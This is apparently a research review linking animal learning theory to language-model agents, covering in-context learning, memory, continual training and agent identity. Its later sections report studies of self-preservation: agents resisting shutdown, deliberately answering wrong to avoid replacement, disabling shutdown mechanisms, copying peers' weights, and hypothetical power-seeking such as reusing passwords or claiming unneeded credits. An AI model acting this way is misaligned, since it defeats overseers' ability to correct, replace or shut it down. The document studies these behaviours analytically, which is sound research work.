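Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, make the strongest case that reinforcement learning emerges in language models while they are in use. After each response, they gave the model a numerical reward, and the next prompt contained all its earlier responses with their rewards. The responses improved as the context grew, even when the same model supplied the rewards.

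The improvement might also come from reading the earlier attempts, regardless of their rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by keeping the attempts and changing the rewards. On two coding benchmarks and a simulated science laboratory, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model improved with experience whether the rewards were true, random or missing. It improved even when the best attempts had the lowest rewards, though it did slightly worse on the coding tasks than with true rewards.

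They also gave six models fixed sets of five attempts at coding problems. The attempts helped in 147 of 360 model-problem pairs, and true rewards gave the best result in only 14 of those. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted a tie with either random or flipped rewards as evidence that rewards made no difference. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards should have given the best result in about a third of the 147, or 49. Ties were therefore probably common, and they could hide a modest effect.

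A more direct experiment measured how often the Qwen model reproduced a program it had already seen. With no earlier attempts in its context, it produced the worst of ten stored programs in 0.7% of samples. The rate rose to 3.1% when all ten were in the context without rewards, and was 2.5% when each was shown with its true reward. Showing the rewards therefore reduced repetition of the worst program, but by much less than including the programs had increased it. Labelling all ten programs as failures reduced the share of samples that matched any of them only from 30.5% to about 27%, compared with 16.3% when the context was empty. Telling the model not to imitate its repeated failures had almost no effect.

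Within a context, a tendency can grow through use, and may do so even when the action fails. This is nearly the opposite of extinction. It also fits the runs in which GPT-4o mini kept raising its additions after reading its own rising series. An agent that has tried a password several times without success may be more likely to try it again because its context is full of attempts to use passwords. Kwon and colleagues studied programs rather than passwords, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test by varying the number of failed attempts in the log.

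The effect may be weaker in the best models. Kwon and colleagues tested models with 4 to 9 billion weights and some mid-range commercial ones, and leave models with more than 100 billion weights as an open question. The research group Epoch AI has frontier models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence of learning. That result is already out of date, because Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

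Results on ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a set of long tasks with feedback, are similar. Agents' performance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, so each doubling of time brings a roughly equal gain in the steep middle part. The speed of learning has doubled about every three months across generations of frontier models.

These gains may come from an agent drawing explicit conclusions from experience, rather than from reward acting as it does in a rat. For example, a player can lose a game, work out why and write "save the cards for the last turn" in its notes, which can change what it does next. The reinforcement in the borrowed claim strengthens whatever came before the reward, whether or not the agent has worked out why it succeeded.

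Signals that resemble prediction errors would be better evidence of animal-like learning if they changed what the model tried next. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) is an early paper on such signals. Xu and colleagues report that zeroing the value neurons in a model's early layters made the "dopamine neurons" in later layers lose their ability to predict errors, while zeroing random neurons had little effect. This could mean that the model calculates the error from the value, or that it could no longer follow the mathematics, since the same intervention ruined its answers. In either case, the signal tracks progress within one answer. Xu and colleagues did not test whether a negative error after a failed attempt makes the model try something different.

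### When the context ends

What a model learns in context lasts only while the text it learned from remains in the context. Suppose the agent with the password habit reads "access denied" and its chance of trying the password again falls from 30% to 5%. If the software starts a fresh context, or summarises the old one and leaves out that message, the chance goes back to 30%. A pigeon's extinguished response can also return in a different place, but the pigeon still remembers the extinction.

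Learning in context also affects only the runs whose context contains the text, and it depends heavily on how the text is arranged. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, moving the best program to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Anyone who can edit the context can also add records of experiences the model never had. An invented log of ten successful password attempts would presumably change the model's behavior about as much as a real one, whereas a rat has to go through its training.

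An agent can carry a lesson into a new context if the lesson is saved. This kind of memory is already common in deployed products. For example, a chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking it up in stored text. *When Memories Get Good*, a forum post, compares these stored notes to the summaries a model writes when its context fills up, because in both cases the model passes compressed information to a future instance.

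Learning within a context can improve an agent's performance substantially. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-weight Qwen model 109 tasks in four settings, such as a single code repository or a single database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. Keeping logs of past attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. The agent looked up less about its surroundings, but it also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work. Adding reinforcement learning that changed the weights raised success only slightly more, to 51.6%, but it helped restore those checks.

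With memory files, an agent can again acquire a lasting response, as an animal can. If it notes that a password in a certain file gave it access to a server, it becomes more likely to use that password next week. If it later notes that the password has stopped working, the result can be something like extinction. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the ten programs with a written reflection on what had gone wrong, the share of samples that matched any of the ten fell to about 12%, below the level with no memory. A raw log of failures may therefore sustain a bad tendency that a good summary of the same failures may stop. A person can also delete a note and remove its effect completely, which is impossible with a rat's memory.

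### Retraining and learning on the job

Developers can also use data from a model's use to update its weights. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor did this in 2026 with Composer, its coding model. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into training reward, updates the weights, runs tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

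Here bad tendencies did grow through use. Composer uses tools by writing commands, and Cursor at first removed from the training data any attempt that contained an invalid command. The model came to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Ordinary failures lowered the probability of the actions behind them, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, some of that probability shifted to invalid commands, which were never penalized. The model also came to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have dropped sharply without intervention.

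Cursor's engineers fixed the broken commands by counting them as failures, which is closer to punishment than to extinction. Until then the habit persisted because what happened to users after a broken command didn't affect the weights. Frequent retraining therefore restores both the acquisition and the loss of responses, but only for outcomes that the reward takes into account. A rat's brain also ignores some outcomes, but nobody can change which ones as quickly as engineers can change a reward.

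An agent that updated its weights while it worked would be closer still to an animal. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by storing an agent's experiences and reusing them for several updates. On an adversarial task, it carried more over to later situations and forgot less than in-context learning did. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) proposes that personal agents use idle hours, such as the night, to review the day's work, repair mistakes and update their weights.

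This was still uncommon in deployed agents in late 2026. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that frontier models did not yet learn continually at scale, and *Sleep-Time Training*, from November, describes the policies of personal agents as frozen. Companies disclose little about how often they update their models, so there may be more systems like Cursor's. The forum post *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that weight-based learning could arrive soon and would undermine alignment research that assumes frozen weights.

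If models do begin to learn through weight updates after deployment, they could lose good tendencies as well as bad ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from users' satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. In animal-learning terms, refusing is undergoing extinction because it is no longer rewarded. The updates change the same weights that hold the model's safety training.

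These updates would not by themselves bring back sensitization, because sensitization makes cues more attractive than their learned value would explain. Ordinary reinforcement would strengthen an agent's response to a password only to the extent that the response raised its score. Something like sensitization would require updates that also amplified the agent's reaction to cues for access in general, including cues that had never led to reward.

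How the updates are stored would affect whether old tendencies can return. A popular method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to adding a sticky note with your own changes to a cookbook. If an agent loses its password habit through this kind of training, the original weights still contain the habit, and removing the additional weights would restore it at full strength.

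## One animal and many model instances

Theories of motivation take for granted that the rat that lacks salt is the same rat that walks to the lever, tastes the brine, learns from it and stays alive. If one rat presses the lever and another gets the brine, the first rat's drive doesn't fall, so its reward is zero in Keramati and Gutkin's formula.

Animals do act for others. A mother rat carries stray pups back to the nest, and a honeybee that stings a bear dies as a result. Biologists explain such acts by the genes that relatives share. An act that helps relatives survive can preserve those genes even if the animal that acted dies. But the mother rat's urge to fetch her pups still depends on her own hormones and brain.

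In a language-model agent, different things fill these roles. Suppose an agent finds a password while coding one afternoon and saves it to a notes file. The weights that produced this action do not change, and the conversation ends that evening. Whatever model reads the file the next day can use the password. In training, too, the run that earns a reward does not benefit from it, because only later attempts use the changed weights.

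### Four candidates for the agent

At least four things could count as "the agent". The weights are a file, which can run on a thousand machines at once or sit unused on a disk. A running conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance, is the model as it processes one context, regardless of which hardware runs it. The trained character, such as Claude, is a set of values and habits that recurs across conversations. The full system combines the model with its memory and tools, including the software, notes, accounts and permissions around it.

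| Candidate | What it could need | What it could gain | What would be its death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage, and a machine to run on | More copies | Deletion of every copy, and perhaps retraining |
| Running conversation | Computing time and room in its context | More time to run | The end of the run |
| Trained character | A model that keeps producing it | Use in more conversations | Retraining into a different character |
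| Agent with memory and tools | A budget, working accounts and its notes | Money, information or new permissions | Loss of its memory and access |

None of these shortages works like hunger, so "need" applies only loosely. One candidate can also persist when another ends. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, notes that Anthropic tells Claude it will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer offers. If it succeeds, a retired model's weights will survive after its conversations stop. A company can also put a newer model into an existing agent, which keeps its notes and accounts but runs on different weights.

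### Conversation or character

The philosopher David Chalmers locates the agent in the conversation. According to the announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, he argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory thread of a conversation, and that these have at least "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A virtual entity can be real even though it runs on many machines, as in his example of an Amazon shopping cart, described in the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*.

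Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out Chalmers's reasons for denying that the individual in a conversation is the model or the hardware. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. As for the hardware, a server in New York may process one message and a server in Texas the next, and each server handles many conversations at once. Chalmers also holds that the same individual continues if the software switches models partway through, because the new model takes over the conversation so far.

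The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. He thinks this is too little to make a lasting individual, and calls the appearance of one an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction after 100 earlier tokens draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these stored results. They can carry something like an intention. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the next line, and helped steer the line towards that word.

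If a different model took over partway through a line, it would have to compute its own intermediate results from the text, and might aim for another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that changing models starts a new mind. Whether or not it does, an unwritten plan to use a password could survive a move to another server, because the same weights would recompute nearly the same results. The plan might be lost if the model changed, or if a summary left out whatever prompted it.

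Other accounts start from the character the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes apparent deception and apparent self-awareness as role-play. In *Large Language Models*, a short statement of his view, Shanahan adds that a model can play many roles at once. On this account, a model that begs not to be switched off is playing a character who would beg, and there need not be anything behind the character that wants to keep running. This is little reassurance if the model has tools, because it may actually disable a shutdown script while playing a character who does so.

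In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues give special status to the Assistant, the character that post-training refines. They are unsure whether all of the system's goals belong to the Assistant. On one extreme view, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. On the other, the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask.

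Between these extremes, the model might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. This deceives users even though neither character lies. Similarly, if training favoured long runs, a model might switch to a fussier character whenever a job was nearly finished, and the run would continue without any character wanting it to.

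The evidence is mixed on whether the Assistant's preferences affect text the model writes outside the Assistant's role. Given a request for a cat poem without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a code notebook and showed no sign of an agent pursuing its own aims. In another test, a user's message said that a coin flip would set the task, with heads meaning a dice problem and tails a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the user's message by saying how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the base model mostly gave the two outcomes about equal probability across variants of the test. Post-training had therefore made the Assistant's preferences affect what the model wrote in the user's turn.

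The character can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models drift away from the Assistant in certain kinds of ordinary conversation. Beckmann and Butlin asked Qwen 3 32B ten times who it was, after a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they edited the stored results for its earlier replies without changing the text, it called itself a "language model" every time.

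A model's apparent values can change with the character it plays. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. When the model plays the Assistant, creative writing activates this direction strongly and writing a phishing email activates it weakly. When the model plays an "evil" character, phishing activates it strongly. A change of character may therefore be the closest thing a model has to a change of bodily state, since it alters the value of an option without any new experience of that option. Because the weights are the same in both cases, the character is also a better candidate than the weights for the thing that has the wants.

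In his forum post *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit questions the search for a single individual. He points out that talk of an AI scheming or preserving its goals implies that "something" is doing so. The post is named after an aspen clone in Utah with around 47,000 trunks. The number of deaths in a storm there depends on whether one counts trunks or clones. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), later work by Douglas, Kulveit and others showed that how a model's identity is framed can influence both its behaviour and its descriptions of itself.

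### What models protect

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five openly available models to say that "I" refers to their weights, running process, model family, goal or preferences. Each version learned one answer from 1,200 short dialogues, which also defined when the thing "I" referred to would end but contained no wishes or value judgements.

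The researchers then asked each version to approve or reject a proposal to end one of these things. Versions that identified with their weights rejected deleting those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The corresponding increase was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. Resistance to losing the things a version did not identify with mostly fell.

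The models also treated copies differently. When told about an identical deployment elsewhere, the original models identified it as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers, compared with 70% for the weights versions and none for the process versions. The weights versions agreed to be replaced by an identical copy 74% of the time, but by an unrelated model only 18% of the time. The process versions rarely agreed to either. The original models showed no attachment to their own copies, since they agreed to the unrelated replacement slightly more often than to the copy (58% versus 47%).

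Hao and Ho conclude that a model can develop a tendency to propagate itself without having any goal, just from being told what it is. But telling a model when it will "end" is hardly neutral if the model has learned from human writing, in which most people would rather not end. The aversion to ending may have come from that writing, and the new training may have taught the models only what counts as ending for them. The models were also choosing from a list of options in a single message, which is very different from trying to stop a deletion.

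A prompt can also supply the object that a model defends. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model judges a software upgrade, sometimes as the deployed system and sometimes as the candidate to replace it. A model counts as biased if it invents costs of switching when it is the deployed system but dismisses the same costs when it is the candidate. The weights are the same in both roles, so a biased model is defending a position that the prompt gave it.

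In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they have tools. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person gave the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to carry out its own shutdown. Across 15 models, agents resisted at least mildly in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the cases with resistance, the step the person needed never happened.

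Some of this looks like protection of the agent itself. Agents taking a knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, compared with 5% when nothing depended on the score. However, a coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in only 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent (51%).

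*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that two well-known earlier studies could not distinguish self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by their dramatic scenarios. Matched pairs like the knowledge test reduce this problem because the agent faces the same decision in both cases and only the consequences differ. They don't remove it, since the scenarios are still invented and one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, played every person and simulated every tool result.

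Models also protect other models. Kahn reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found this in all seven models they tested, some of which inflated another model's scores or copied its weights to a different server. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when a peer was present, but 1% of the time without one. In the SurvAIval scenarios that asked agents to shut down a subagent or another instance of the same model, 70% of the cases where agents resisted involved direct intervention, such as cancelling the shutdown. This doesn't show that a model regards the other one as itself, because people also protect their colleagues. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers don't know the cause, and list role-playing and an overgeneralised idea of harm among the possibilities.

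### Hard cases

Suppose an agent learns that another will replace it tonight, and it copies its notes to a file for its successor. The running conversation ends whether or not it leaves notes. The agent, understood as a system with memory and tools, continues even if the successor is another company's model, though the character probably doesn't. Leaving notes is usually just good work, but it becomes power-seeking if the file contains a password that the overseers meant to withdraw along with the old agent.

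An experimenter could vary the successor to find out what the agent is trying to preserve. If the agent cares only about the work, it should write equally good notes for two equally competent successors, whether or not they share its weights. If it writes better notes for a copy of itself, it cares about something besides the work.

A thousand instances of one model working together share weights, but each has its own context. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, a forum post, points out that AIs can share weights without sharing a reward, and vice versa. Developers can reward two instances for their combined work on a maths problem, or reward Claude and GPT jointly. Training on a shared reward favours helping the other instance, while scoring each instance separately may leave them competing for the same computing time. So copies of a model will not necessarily work as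 a team.

In the simplest case, a user closes a chat. Only the conversation ends, since the weights are unharmed, the character continues elsewhere and any saved notes survive. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to resist this. Animals that die young leave no offspring, so evolution has selected against early death. Training attempts also end, but ending carries no penalty in itself because the update depends on the score. This would change if longer runs scored higher, for example because developers rewarded the time that users spent chatting.

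### What has to last

Some claims about self-preservation apply only to an individual that continues over time. Hunger that builds up, a craving that grows with every dose, fear of one's own death, and giving something up today to have more tomorrow all require an individual with its own history. A running conversation could have such a history for hours or days, and an agent with memory files could have one for much longer. The weights alone could not, because use does not change them.

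Other claims require only a goal that outlasts the instance. An agent whose goal is to get a report filed on Friday has a reason to resist a shutdown on Thursday if nobody else will file it, but not if a competent replacement is ready. Hao and Ho's goal versions approved replacement by an identical copy 95% of the time, although they still had the same goal to protect.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of both kinds of self-preservation. When they replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of episodes, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When they instead made the work less likely to fail without the agent, cases in which agents cited the task fell to about 6%, and the other cases did not change. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but the stated reasons changed as real ones would. A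 reliable replacement may therefore remove much of the resistance that comes from a goal, without affecting the resistance that comes from a character's attachment to itself.

Resources can also accumulate without a continuing individual or a lasting goal. On a cold evening, thousands of identical thermostats switch on at about the same time and can strain the power grid, although none of them responds to the others. Short-lived model instances can similarly act alike because they share weights. Suppose that in 2% of runs, an instance comes across a shared account and adds a permission it doesn't need, and nobody removes it. After a thousand runs, the account has about 20 extra permissions. They accumulate because the account persists between runs, even though no instance remembers adding one or plans to use them.

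A rat eating for itself eventually has enough, whereas new instances will keep adding permissions unless something in their contexts stops them. But these permissions would be easier to take away than an animal's food, because the model would not resist a person who removed all 20 unless it had a separate tendency to defend what it finds.

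## Cue-triggered tendencies without drives

A tendency left by training and activated by context is enough to make a model instance add an unneeded permission to a shared account. The instance doesn't have to be hungry or expect to benefit later. This part of the animal analogy is the most likely to hold for language models, because it assumes so little about bodies. Reinforcement can leave several such tendencies in one agent, and when a situation activates more than one, they compete to control what the agent does.

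A small network shows this fairly clearly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Three features of a maze predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which helped to predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path. A planner with cheese as its goal would use the path length, so nearby cheese seems to have acted as a cue that triggered the network's pursuit of it.

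Dispositions in language models can depend on context just as strongly. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models that had picked up a Hitler persona from fine-tuning identified as Hitler 31% of the time without a system prompt. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised this to 69%, and an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying lowered it to zero. But these models learned from example texts, so the result doesn't show that reward would create such dispositions.

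### What shard theory claims

In Turner and Pope's shard theory, a "shard" is a tendency activated by particular contexts. In CHAI's example, a person's reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and these thoughts then come more easily in similar situations.

According to the theory, most shards concern things in the world as the agent understands it. A baby whose brain rewards the taste of sugar comes to want juice, rather than the taste signal or the reward. When the baby sees a juice bottle, the juice shard makes a "bid" to the baby's planning in whatever way has led to juice before, perhaps by bringing up a memory of drinking. If an interesting adult walks past, another shard bids too, and the baby may go back and forth between the adult and the bottle. A shard need not do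 any planning itself.

According to the theory, the order of experiences also matters a great deal, because a tendency that gains influence early changes what the agent does and so what gets reinforced next. Its supporters expect that developers could learn to choose tasks and rewards that reliably produce good values. These claims are in tension, because if small accidents early in training change the result, developers have to control those accidents too.

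In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Pope explained what the theory takes from human learning. He said that the brain learns less from reward than from prediction, and that the genome gives the cortex a starting structure that contains little information about behaviour. He therefore thinks the best way to give an AI human-like values is to reproduce the process that forms them in people. He compares this to copying a painting by repainting it, which may reproduce the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint, whereas a photograph would capture only the image.

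Human reward circuits work throughout life, while developers usually add reinforcement to language models after pre-training. Pope welcomed a method that mixes human preferences into pre-training because it reduces this difference.

Pope also divides human values into which plans come to mind and how people rank those plans. Someone trying to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of calling the fire brigade, and probably never considers an explosion that would throw her body clear. A cue could therefore make a language-model agent rank taking a resource above the alternatives, or it could just make the agent consider taking it.

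### Objections to the theory

Nobody has given a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network. If any behaviour can be attributed to a shard, the theory explains nothing. Its defenders reply that a shard has to come from reinforcement the agent actually received, so a theorist cannot invent one to explain every behaviour. Where a shard came from is hard to check in people, who have no record of their rewards, but developers can keep such a record for a model. A good test would be to predict from the training record alone which cues will trigger which actions. The maze researchers had a simpler task, because they fitted their prediction to the network's observed behaviour.

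Other critics point out that many human values are partly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly blank cortex. This objection matters less for AI, since a network's weights start out random. But pre-training gives a language model many human tendencies before task reinforcement begins.

A different objection grants that shards exist but doubts that they will stay separate. A tendency to look after one's health can steer a person away from the sweet shop, so the craving for sweets never gets triggered or reinforced. In a toy model, each tendency i has a strength sᵢ, and the agent follows it with probability

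exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Two equally strong tendencies each win half the time. If each round of training strengthens only the one that plans ahead, by 0.1, it wins about 95% of the time after 30 rounds and 99% after 50.

Shard theory itself predicts something like this, so the objection is mainly a problem for people who find the theory reassuring. The resulting planner could pursue one aim consistently across many situations even if, as some defenders reply, it still consists of shards and what it plans for depends on which shards went into it. The toy model does require training to continue, because the strengths don't change in an agent with fixed weights. Such an agent could still reason its way to a consistent policy within one context.

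When Turner and Pope wrote, language models didn't yet routinely produce long reasoning before acting. An agent that sees a password and writes three paragraphs about whether to use it doesn't much resemble a baby reaching for juice. A supporter could say that bids were always supposed to work through planning, so a sentence such as "the admin password would speed this up" is what a bid should look like. The o3 checkpoints that worked for a grader's approval are harder to reconcile with the theory, since its supporters expected most shards to concern things other than such approval.

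Written reasoning is also an unreliable record of what caused a choice. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which models often changed their answer after a hint but mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. Pope similarly says that ChatGPT is very often wrong about how it thinks, though its answers are still evidence. So researchers can use written reasoning to help choose what to test, but they still have to run the tests.

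### Four explanations of one act

Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a slow database query. In the company's cloud console, it sees a notice that 5,000 unused computing credits will expire tonight, and it fills in the form to claim them even though the task doesn't require them.

*SysAdmin* (2026) tests for power-seeking by having a model work as a system administrator. It defines the minimum resources and permissions that each task requires, and treats anything beyond this as a possible sign of power-seeking. Claiming the credits goes beyond the minimum, but there are at least four explanations for why the agent did it.

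The form-filling could be a habit that the notice triggers because similar actions scored well in training, regardless of what the agent expects from the credits. It could come from an incentive-like pull, in which the notice makes the credits attractive and so strengthens any action that would get them. The agent could be seeking the credits as part of a plan, because it expects them to help with some goal. Or it could be imitating a character who would fill in the form, such as a thrifty engineer who hates waste.

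Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a similar list for AI misbehaviour in general, and include a more ordinary possibility: the model is following an ambiguous instruction. If the company told the agent to make good use of its cloud budget, that instruction may be enough to explain the behaviour.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists separate habits from actions done for their results by making the result worthless. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, those averse to the earned food pressed it less than the others did.

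Pressing produced no food in this test, so a rat could not learn to stop by tasting the food. To press less, it had to combine what it knew about the lever with what it had since learned about the food. The control rats had an aversion to the free food, and a later test confirmed that their aversion was about as strong as the other group's. The drop in pressing was therefore not a general effect of having acquired an aversion.

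Animals often fail the test after long training and go on pressing for food they no longer want. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with only limited training pressed less for a flavour they had just drunk their fill of. The same animal can pass the test on one response and fail it on another. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports that rats with an aversion to their food pressed the lever as much as other rats but went to the food dish less.

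The predictions for an incentive-like pull are less obvious. The salt lever became attractive as soon as the rats were short of salt, which suggests that a cue's pull depends on the current value of its reward. But Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, found that part of the pull can remain after the reward loses value. When rats had eaten their fill of a food, its cue no longer made them work harder for other food, but it still steered them towards the action that earned that same food.

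Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, found that satiety did disrupt this steering. They note that eating a lot of one food may also dull an animal's response to that food's taste and smell, so the disruption need not come from a loss of value. *Alcohol devaluation has dissociable effects on distinct components of alcohol behaviour* reports that reducing the value of alcohol made human participants choose it less overall but did not detectably weaken the effect of alcohol cues on their choices. With 62 participants, the study could have missed a modest weakening.

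If the notice exerts a pull, devaluation should therefore reduce claiming overall but leave the notice's effect in place. Suppose the agent claims credits in 60% of runs with the notice and 20% of runs without it, where the agent can find the form only through a menu. The odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so the notice multiplies them by six. If devaluation divides both odds by four, the rates fall to about 27% and 6%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 21, but the notice still multiplies the odds by six.

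To run the test on the agent, an experimenter could add a message that the cloud company no longer accepts the credits and that they can't be sold or exchanged. In a control condition, the same message would be about storage vouchers instead. If claims for credits fell equally in both conditions, the agent would probably be reacting to bad news about the company. The form should return only "received", so the agent can't learn from the result. Each claim should also use up one of a limited number of steps, because otherwise a planner would have no reason to avoid claiming worthless credits.

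The experimenter also has to check that the agent believed the message. In *Stimulus control of habits*, researchers gave rats a final session with real food and counted the pellets they left. The equivalent check for an agent would be to offer separate copies of it a choice between the credits and something slightly useful.

Devaluation alone can't separate all four explanations, since a sensible character would also ignore worthless credits. Two further changes, both made while the credits still have value, help separate them.

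| Explanation | Credits become worthless | A new command replaces the form | The prompt describes a different character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Claims as often as before | Claims much less | Little change |
| Incentive-like pull | Claims less, but the notice still has an effect | Uses the new command | Little change |
| Planned means | Stops claiming | Uses the new command | Little change if its goal stays the same |
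| Imitation | Does what the character would do | Uses the new command if the character would | Claims more or less, to suit the character |

Imitation and planning remain hard to tell apart, because a model can imitate a character who plans. Changing either the character or the facts would then change what the model does. Someone who wants the agent to leave the credits alone may only need to know that both changes work.

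Other complications come from how language models work. An agent that doesn't use the new command may be unable to use it, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests what an agent can do before judging what it is trying to do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that models can get stuck repeating the same output, so only the first claim in a fresh context should count.

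Experiments that change one detail of a prompt are already easy to run. The pipeline in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) runs them automatically and collects 30 responses for each version. In one case, a model flagged a missing file only after the researchers removed a rule telling it to reply with "NO other text". Thirty responses would be enough to detect a drop in claims from 60% to zero. But at rates near 50%, two sets of 30 must differ by about 26 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Distinguishing a habit from a behavior that drops by 10 points would take roughly 400 responses per condition.

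### What models report about their own motivation

Asking the agent how much it wants the credits would be easier. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate their motivation for 264 tasks from 0 to 100. The tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion. The models attempted them in separate sessions, and a language model graded the results.

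When a model rated its motivation for the same task twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. The correlation between motivation and overall performance was between 0.33 and 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked about motivation, so the ratings account for about 11% to 17% of the variation in performance. When the models had to choose between two tasks, they also tended to pick the one they had rated higher, though this tendency was modest in some models. The model with the weakest tendency would choose a task rated 50 points higher about 69% of the time.

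Nahum and colleagues also shifted the ratings by adding a sentence at the start of the prompt. A promise of $1,000 for success raised the ratings and made a model more likely to choose the task. The ratings fell when the sentence warned that the task was probably too hard and there was no point in trying, and models then avoided the task or put less effort into it. Encouraging sentences had mixed effects on effort and performance.

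Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation organises the models' behaviour, though they don't claim it exists as an internal state. But a shared cause could explain much of the correlation between motivation and performance. A model can't count to a billion, so it will do badly however motivated it is, and people seldom write about such tasks with enthusiasm. The discouraging sentence also resembles an instruction, and a model that follows instructions would try less hard after reading it.

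The models had no way to spend $1,000, so the promise of money was, unintentionally, the closest the study came to a devaluation test. An agent planning to get money for its own use should have ignored the offer. The models may have inferred that the task was important to the user, or responded as a person in a story would. Promising payment in a currency that no longer exists would have been a useful extra condition.

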